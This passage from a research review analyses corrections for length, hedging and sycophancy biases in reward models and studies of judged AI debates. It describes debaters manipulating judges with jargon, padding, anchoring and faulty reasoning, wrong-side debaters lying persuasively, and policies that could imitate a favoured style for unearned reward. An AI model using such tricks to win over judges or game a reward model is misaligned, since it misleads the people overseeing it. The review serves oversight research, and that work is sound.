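| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, had the common bias toward longer answers. Its accuracy was no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions came from their length. The correction removed this advantage and left its accuracy at chance on both.

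The four newer reward models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for verbosity, and the models ended up penalising correct solutions for being long. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, though part of this drop was justified if Llama made mistakes while expanding the solutions. The correction recovered most of the loss for three of the four models, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to distinguish from chance.

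On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the length correction lowered mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 2.2 points. The researchers had decided to tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous, because about 5 points separate the first and fifth reward models on that leaderboard.

The correction reduced the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa. For the newer reward models, it slightly raised a correlation that started between 0.27 and 0.47. These models gave higher rewards to longer answers overall, but penalised verbose solutions when correctness was fixed. Both results make sense if longer answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be better, or if the penalty is specific to mathematics. A developer who saw only the positive correlation would conclude that these models overvalue length. A correction that pushed the correlation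 to zero, as local regression does, could worsen the penalty on correct solutions.

### Hedging and stated confidence

The reward models penalized hedged correct answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points. To correct this, the researchers found a hedging direction from pairs that gave the same answer with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Removing this direction brought the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model.

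A small penalty doesn't guarantee the right order of direct and hedged answers. These are the results for Skywork-Qwen-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where every figure would ideally be 100%.

| Desired preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer over direct wrong answer | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| Hedged correct answer over direct wrong answer | 55.6% | 79.9% |
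| Direct correct answer over hedged correct answer, where the reward model already ranked the correct answer first | 99.8% | 69.6% |

The correction helped a lot with wrong answers, but it also removed part of a justified preference for stating correct answers directly. On questions where the reward model had ranked a wrong answer first, it chose the direct version of the correct answer only 49.7% of the time after the correction, down from 98.7%. The remaining preference for directness therefore depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer, even though the hedging direction contained no information about correctness. A large, general bonus for directness had apparently masked a weaker signal of uncertainty.

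The hedging correction also worked on ordinary answers. It changed the preferred answer in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the old ones (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale). Mean accuracy stayed at 70.1%.

The best correction strength for stated confidence varied between reward models. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They measured calibration as the correlation between that label and whether the reward model chose the correct answer when no label was added.

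| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut that of the two Llama-based models by more than half. Those two were better calibrated to begin with, so their preference for high confidence probably carried more useful information. At α = 1.5, the correction subtracts more than the whole component and reverses its sign, which destroys nearly all of the calibration. To choose a strength, a developer needs questions with known answers. (DeBERTa's calibration never rose above 0.04.)

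### Agreement with the user

Projection was much less effective against sycophancy. The researchers added the user's answer to each question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On questions that a reward model could answer without this hint, the five models still sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time when the user was wrong. When the user was right, they agreed between 60% and almost 100% of the time.

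Removing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement usually reduced warranted agreement too. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, agreement with wrong users fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on questions the reward model could answer alone, and agreement with correct users fell from 82.6% to 37.2% on questions it could not. The correction therefore prevented about 14 errors per hundred cases of the first kind and caused about 45 per hundred of the second. It would reduce total errors only if the first kind were more than three times as common.

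The activations don't seem to contain a simple direction for unwarranted agreement. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored from 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for length and hedging. Whether agreement is warranted depends on whether the user's claim is true, which one fixed direction can't indicate.

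A reward model's bias toward sycophancy may also overlap with its bias toward length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting the two biases occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. Correcting for length could therefore change how much the model favours agreement, so developers should check for this side effect.

### Model-specific writing styles

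*One Bias After Another* also tested whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated how likely 4,800 answers were under that model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated the result with the reward.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but a few were much larger. The largest, 0.37, was between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. If this is a bias, a policy that already writes like Qwen2.5 will receive unearned reward, and other policies can raise their reward by imitating its phrasing. Controlling for length and markdown would not remove such a bias.

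However, the answers also differed in content, so the correlations may partly reflect quality. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although they came from three developers and several base models. Perhaps good answers tend to resemble what that model would write. The reward models also show little sign of favouring text typical of related models. The rewards of Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is built on Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of 0.06 with resemblance to Qwen3-8B and 0.17 with resemblance to Llama 3.1 8B. To determine whether the correlations reflect a bias towards certain models' styles, researchers would need to rephrase the same content in different models' styles.

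### Correcting several features at once

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct for five features together: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. Using 500 pairs of answers, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. They aim to measure a controlled direct effect with the neurons as mediators, which is the reward an answer would get if the reward model's internal signals for these features never varied.

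They compared this method with local regression on *RM-Bench*, where good and bad answers each come in plainer and more elaborate versions. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the good answer scored higher.

| Reward model and correction | Good answer more elaborate | Same style | Bad answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
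| GRM, neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

A reward model's bias toward elaborate answers inflates its accuracy when the good answer is the more elaborate one, so removing the bias should lower the figures in the first column. Shinoda and colleagues nevertheless count those falls against local regression and present their own method as free of this trade-off. For GRM, local regression worked nearly as well as a good correction should. Accuracy became almost the same whichever answer was more elaborate, and it fell by only 1.3 points when the styles matched. For FsfairX, local regression overcorrected and created a preference for plainer answers. The neuron method avoided the trade-off mainly by leaving the bias almost unchanged in both reward models.

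Its benefits in training may therefore come from something else. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with GRM's rewards, the neuron correction raised the policy's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% but did not shorten its answers.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the final weights w instead of the activations h. Because the reward is a weighted sum, reducing w along a direction changes the reward exactly as much as removing that direction from h, so the algebra is the same as for probe removal. BiasReducer learns edits for features such as length, formatting, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, and adds a new step that selects which edits to apply to each new dataset. The selection depends on how strongly the rewards vary with each feature and how much each edit would change the rewards, and it needs no preference labels. Liu and colleagues do use labelled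 data from elsewhere to set the strengths of the edits, and they limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy.

Across five reward models, a combination of edits raised mean accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on a set of arena votes in which style conflicts with the human preference. A reward model would also move towards 50% on such pairs if it stopped rewarding style but got no better at recognising quality. The 8.3-point gain was measured only on the hard *RM-Bench* comparisons, and a large gain there can come with an equally large loss on the easy ones, as it did for FsfairX with local regression.

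The effect of the edits also depended on how Liu and colleagues chose the direction. With a single edit per dataset, the gain on the hard comparisons was 6.2 points when they based directions on how the activations vary with each feature, but only 0.5 points when they took directions from the decoder of the network that had learned the features.

### Graders of step-by-step mathematics

Some reward models grade every step of a mathematical solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that these graders reward length too. When they lengthened steps by repeating or rewording them without changing the reasoning, the scores rose. Their correction can be written as

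corrected score = s × (r − c) − α × length

where r is the grader's score for the step, c and α are constants, and s is a number between 0 and 1 from a second network, the bias estimator. In the full method, Zheng and colleagues train the two networks together. The training objective rewards the estimator for tracking length and penalises the grader for doing so, while their combined output has to predict whether the step is correct.

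Zheng and colleagues describe the estimator as a way to subtract the part of the score that comes from length, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A larger s lowers the score when r is below c but raises it when r is above c. Only the last term always penalizes length. This fits their results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where removing the last term made the chosen solutions 58% longer but lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

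In mathematics, researchers can check whether a correction helps to find right answers. The original grader, choosing among 16 solutions by Llama 3 70B to each MATH500 problem, picked a correct one 44.8% of the time. With CoLD, the figure was 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. Adding only the estimator and the length penalty to the unchanged grader gave 48.0%, so most of the gain did not require retraining. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, the full method gained only 0.2 and 1.0 points.

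Local regression made the choices worse on the same test, lowering accuracy from 44.8% to 39.0%. A likely reason is that it assumes steps of every length are equally good on average. Zheng and colleagues point out that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so there is good reason to score them low. Subtracting the average reward at each length removes that penalty. A solution's overall score is the lowest score among its steps, so raising the score of one bad short step can be enough to make a wrong solution win.

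## Presentation effects in judged debates

Debate is meant for questions where the judge can't check the answer and has to rely on two opposing debaters, often copies of the same AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so honest debaters should tend to win.

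Persuasion is harder to treat as a nuisance variable in judged debates than in arena rankings, because a debater's task is to persuade and a good argument should change the judge's mind. A well-chosen quotation, a clear structure and a full reply to the other side make a case more persuasive, often by helping the judge see what is true. A control that removed the effect of everything persuasive would therefore leave the judge guessing.

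When the correct answers are known, researchers can distinguish a shift towards one side from a loss of accuracy. Suppose that judges are right in 60% of debates, and that a trick raises the chances of the side using it by 10 percentage points. Accuracy is then 70% when the correct debater uses the trick and 50% when the wrong one does. If both use it equally often, average accuracy stays at 60%, even though the trick changes many verdicts. Accuracy falls only if the trick works better for wrong debaters or if they use it more. They probably do use it more, since correct debaters can rely on the facts.

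### Controls built into the debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. For comparison, they tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The adviser argued for the right answer half of the time, and the judge didn't know when.

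They built three controls into the design:

- *Word limits:* over three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words per argument and a single adviser up to 300. Judges therefore read at most 900 words either way.
- *Swapped sides:* when two different debaters met, they argued each question twice and exchanged answers in between, because some answers are easier to defend. AI judges also read each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite order.
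- *Verified quotations:* software compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches. The judges' instructions were to trust only those.

Unlike style control, a word limit restricts the difference in length before the judge reads anything. But a tight limit favours the wrong answer if the correct one takes longer to explain.

Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments because they couldn't tell whether a change to their method had produced better arguments or only longer ones. To measure the effect of length, they had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and entered the six debaters in a tournament over 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters who wrote more earned higher ratings.

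The researchers call this a verbosity bias, but the test did not control for evidence, and a 300-word argument has room for more of it. Because the ratings measure wins rather than correctness, they show that length helps a debater, but not that it makes judges wrong more often. In the main experiments, the researchers asked for 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150, so one side could still write twice as much as the other.

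A GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could quote and argue, so the debaters' own prose, on balance, helped the wrong side. Deleting that prose was therefore a more effective control than any limit on its length, but Khan and colleagues kept it because quotations with arguments are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. Quotations alone would also help little with questions that can't be answered from a trusted text.

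### Better persuasion with two debaters and with one adviser

Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. The corresponding figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time using only AI judges. Their main method was best-of-N, in which a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive version of each argument. They rated each of 20 debaters on the same 400-point scale that arenas use. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

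Part of the decline with a single adviser is simple arithmetic. Since the adviser is right half of the time,

judge's accuracy = (win rate when right + 100% − win rate when wrong) / 2

If an adviser is right half the time, and wins 80% of debates when right and 60% when wrong, the judge's accuracy is 60%. If optimisation raises those win rates to 90% and 85%, accuracy falls to 52.5%. If the adviser always wins, it falls to 50%.

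Only one side can win a debate, so making both debaters more persuasive changes the judge's accuracy only if one side gains more than the other. Khan and colleagues estimated two ratings for each debater, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer, and found a wider gap between them for more persuasive debaters. On this scale, when two copies of the same model debate and its rating for defending the correct answer is 200 points higher, the judge is right about 76% of the time.

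Some of that persuasiveness came from evidence. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, chose longer quotations, and invented fewer. Controlling for quotations as a presentation feature would have removed part of what made the judges more accurate.

Part of the gap in favor of the truth may exist because the debaters were chat models trained to be honest, which often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this effect, but some of it may remain. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that deceive readily.

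### Altering one side of a detective debate

Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, whereas Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, altered only one debater. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who had not read the story.

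The alterations targeted four weaknesses in human judgement: anchoring (giving too much weight to what one hears first), overlooking faulty reasoning, trusting jargon and preferring longer arguments. Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, two for each combination of weakness and side, making 68 debates across the four stories. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the real culprit.

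The regression has a single predictor:

log-odds that the judge picks side A = α + β × X

X is +1 if side A's case was altered, −1 if side B's was and 0 if neither was. The intercept α captures any general preference for side A, which always spoke first, and β measures the shift towards the altered side. The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β.

| Debate | Participants | Chose side A | Regression's estimate |
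|---|---|---|---|
| Side A altered | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Neither altered | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side B altered | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The effect in percentage points is half the difference between the estimates in the top and bottom rows. It is 8.6 points towards the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

The regression fits the middle row badly because it assumes that altering side A's case and altering side B's have equal and opposite effects. Compared with the unaltered debates, altering B's case moved judges 21 points towards B, but altering A's moved them 4 points away from A. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so chance could explain the mismatch, though one this large would be fairly unlikely. It is safer to read 8.6 points as a comparison between altering one side and altering the other than as the gain a debater can expect over an unaltered debate.

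None of the four types of alteration had a significant effect by itself:

| Alteration | Shift towards altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer arguments | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The study had about 74 participants per type, too few to detect effects of this size separately. The estimates are also too close together to rank.

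The treatment changed more than presentation. The longer versions added a supporting reason, so part of the largest estimated effect may be a sensible response to a fuller case. Faulty reasoning is a flaw in the argument itself. Jargon comes closest to a change in presentation alone.

The researchers also showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe alterations that had already worked on an AI judge, and typical jargon or padding would probably have less effect. However, training debaters to win over AI judges would select for persuasive alterations in a similar way, which makes the result more relevant to that danger.

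The alterations changed verdicts but did not lower average accuracy. Based on the published counts, participants named the culprit in about 51% of both altered and unaltered debates. The average stayed the same because the design altered each side equally often, so the effects cancelled out. Accuracy was roughly 60% when the culprit's accuser had the altered case and 43% when the other side had it, assuming the two groups were about equal in size, as planned. A developer who rewarded debaters for winning would reward the alteration whichever side used it.

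An accuracy of 51% is also hardly better than guessing, so these debates gave the judges little help. Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspects whom earlier readers of the stories had most often believed guilty. Judges who start so uncertain may be easier to sway than Khan and colleagues' human judges, who saw verified quotations and were right 88% of the time.

The study reports a larger effect for speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the same side always spoke first within a story, so this compares two stories with two others. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the cases of a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, which were also the stories that participants who explained their verdicts solved most often. The difference could therefore come entirely from the stories. The 8.6-point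 estimate doesn't have this problem, because every story had alterations on both sides. But it rests on only four stories, and its interval reflects variation between participants, not between stories.

Participants who noticed the alteration seemed less swayed by it. The 88 who correctly identified the more biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants answered the bias question after giving their verdict, and they may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. They reported bias nearly as often in unaltered debates (49%) as in altered ones (55%).

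### Content, style and belief in human debates

Researchers were separating the factors that make debaters persuasive before AI models could debate. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) studied 118 public debates to find out how much of a victory came from having the better arguments. A live audience voted before and after each debate.

Their method treats the strength of each topic as a hidden variable:

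1. Software divides the transcript into topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty.
2. Each topic is either strong or weak for each side.
3. The model counts features of the language, such as questions, hedges and pronouns, separately for strong and weak topics. Three uses of "you" on a strong topic count as 3 for "you, strong" and 0 for "you, weak".
4. It subtracts one side's counts from the other's, multiplies the differences by learned weights and predicts the winner from the result. For a new debate, it looks for the pattern of strong and weak topics that gives each side its highest score.

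A model that combined language features with topic strengths predicted 73.7% of winners, compared with 66.1% for a standard classifier that used the same language features alone. The difference is only nine debates, and 73.7% was the best result among several versions of the method, the lowest of which scored 67.8%. Ratings by human readers are more convincing evidence. Without knowing who had won, the readers rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers', though they often disagreed with one another.

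The method also shows why one coefficient per style feature may be too simple for debates. Speakers with strong topics used more "we" and negative emotion, while speakers with weak topics used more "you" and cheerful language. If style depends on how good a speaker's material is, controlling for style risks over-adjustment. "Strong" here means persuasive to an audience. The debates had no known answers, so the study can't show whether the correct side won.

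The judge's own beliefs matter too. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, where voters could list their politics and religion. One test used debates on religion between people of different faiths or none. The test included only voters who shared one debater's outlook and had changed their minds, and it used logistic regression to predict which debater had convinced each voter.

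Always guessing the more common winning side gave 56.1% accuracy. Knowing only which debater shared the voter's religious outlook gave 65.4%, as did the best combination of language features, and belief and language together gave 66.4%. Once the regression included belief, personal pronouns no longer helped and only the emotional associations of the words did. Belief and language were equally useful on this test and largely overlapped, although Durmus and Cardie conclude from all their tests that prior beliefs matter more. Leaving belief out of a study can therefore make votes that came from a shared outlook look like an effect of the debater's wording.

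### AI judges of speeches and arguments

An AI judge can agree with people about which speeches are better and still score them differently. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 opening speeches, each already rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. The gap depended on the source of the speech. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

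A debate verdict depends only on the difference between the sides, so a judge's strictness changes verdicts when it is greater for one kind of writer than another, but not when it is the same for everyone. Researchers had GPT-4.1 write new speeches of about 600 words, and all five judges they selected rated these above the human experts' speeches. An analysis of one judge's explanations suggests that it judged GPT-4.1's speeches the clearest and most coherent. Nobody collected human ratings of these speeches, so it is uncertain whether people would agree, or whether the arguments were better or only more smoothly written.

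Researchers have also tried to control AI judges through prompting. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments with rankings from a formal theory of how arguments support and attack one another. Agreement varied with argument length under a plain prompt, but with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning it stayed high at every length, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. This length effect is different from a preference for long arguments, because a judge can be less reliable on arguments of a certain length without favouring them.

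*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a simpler instruction. Its rules state that the judge will disregard speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. The AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers left its verdicts out of their main findings. They did not compare juries with and without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

### How judges change their minds

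Asking judges for a verdict before and after a debate controls for what they already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

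Because the claims had known answers, the study can also separate useful from harmful persuasion. When a single adviser was right and the judge started out wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. When the adviser was wrong and the judge started out right, the judge switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. Judges who started out right were much less likely to switch to the wrong answer in debates than with a single adviser.

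*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) later found an even larger gain. The experiment tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, limited debaters to 100 words per turn and swapped the order of the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started 10 points lower, and its percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing.

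AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs before the debates. Debate mostly moved the judge further towards those beliefs. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when they were true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when they were false, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

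### Do any AI debate studies use style control?

No AI debate study appears to adjust its verdicts for style as arenas do. Khan and colleagues' ratings have the same form as arena ratings but include no style features. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) rates four AI debaters in the same way on moral and other subjective questions. Rahman and colleagues use logistic regression but control for the judge's beliefs, politics or place of residence, and experience with language models. Liu and colleagues' predictor indicates which side they altered and does not measure any feature of the text.

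The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues suggests that an adjustment might be worth trying, because something other than the rated quality of the arguments affected who won. Models won more often when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. But when another AI judge compared pairs of arguments directly, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's own position, particularly for clarity and relevance. The second speaker also had a significant advantage when debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, and an analyst could safely control for speaking order.

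Known answers would allow a more informative regression than an arena can run. For a feature such as jargon, it could be

log-odds that the judge is right = τ + γ₁ × (jargon on the correct side) − γ₂ × (jargon on the wrong side)

τ is the advantage of the truth when neither side uses jargon. If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, jargon affects verdicts, but its effects cancel out when both sides use the same amount. If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, accuracy falls as both sides use more jargon, and debaters trained to win would make the judge less accurate.

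An arena-style adjustment would report only τ, which is reasonable for jargon but misleading for verified quotations. The correct debater usually has more of the story to quote, so quotations mediate the effect of being right on winning. Setting them to zero would hide the main way debate helped Khan and colleagues' judges. The regression would also need far more verdicts than Liu and colleagues' 369, which were too few to establish a coefficient for any single type of alteration.
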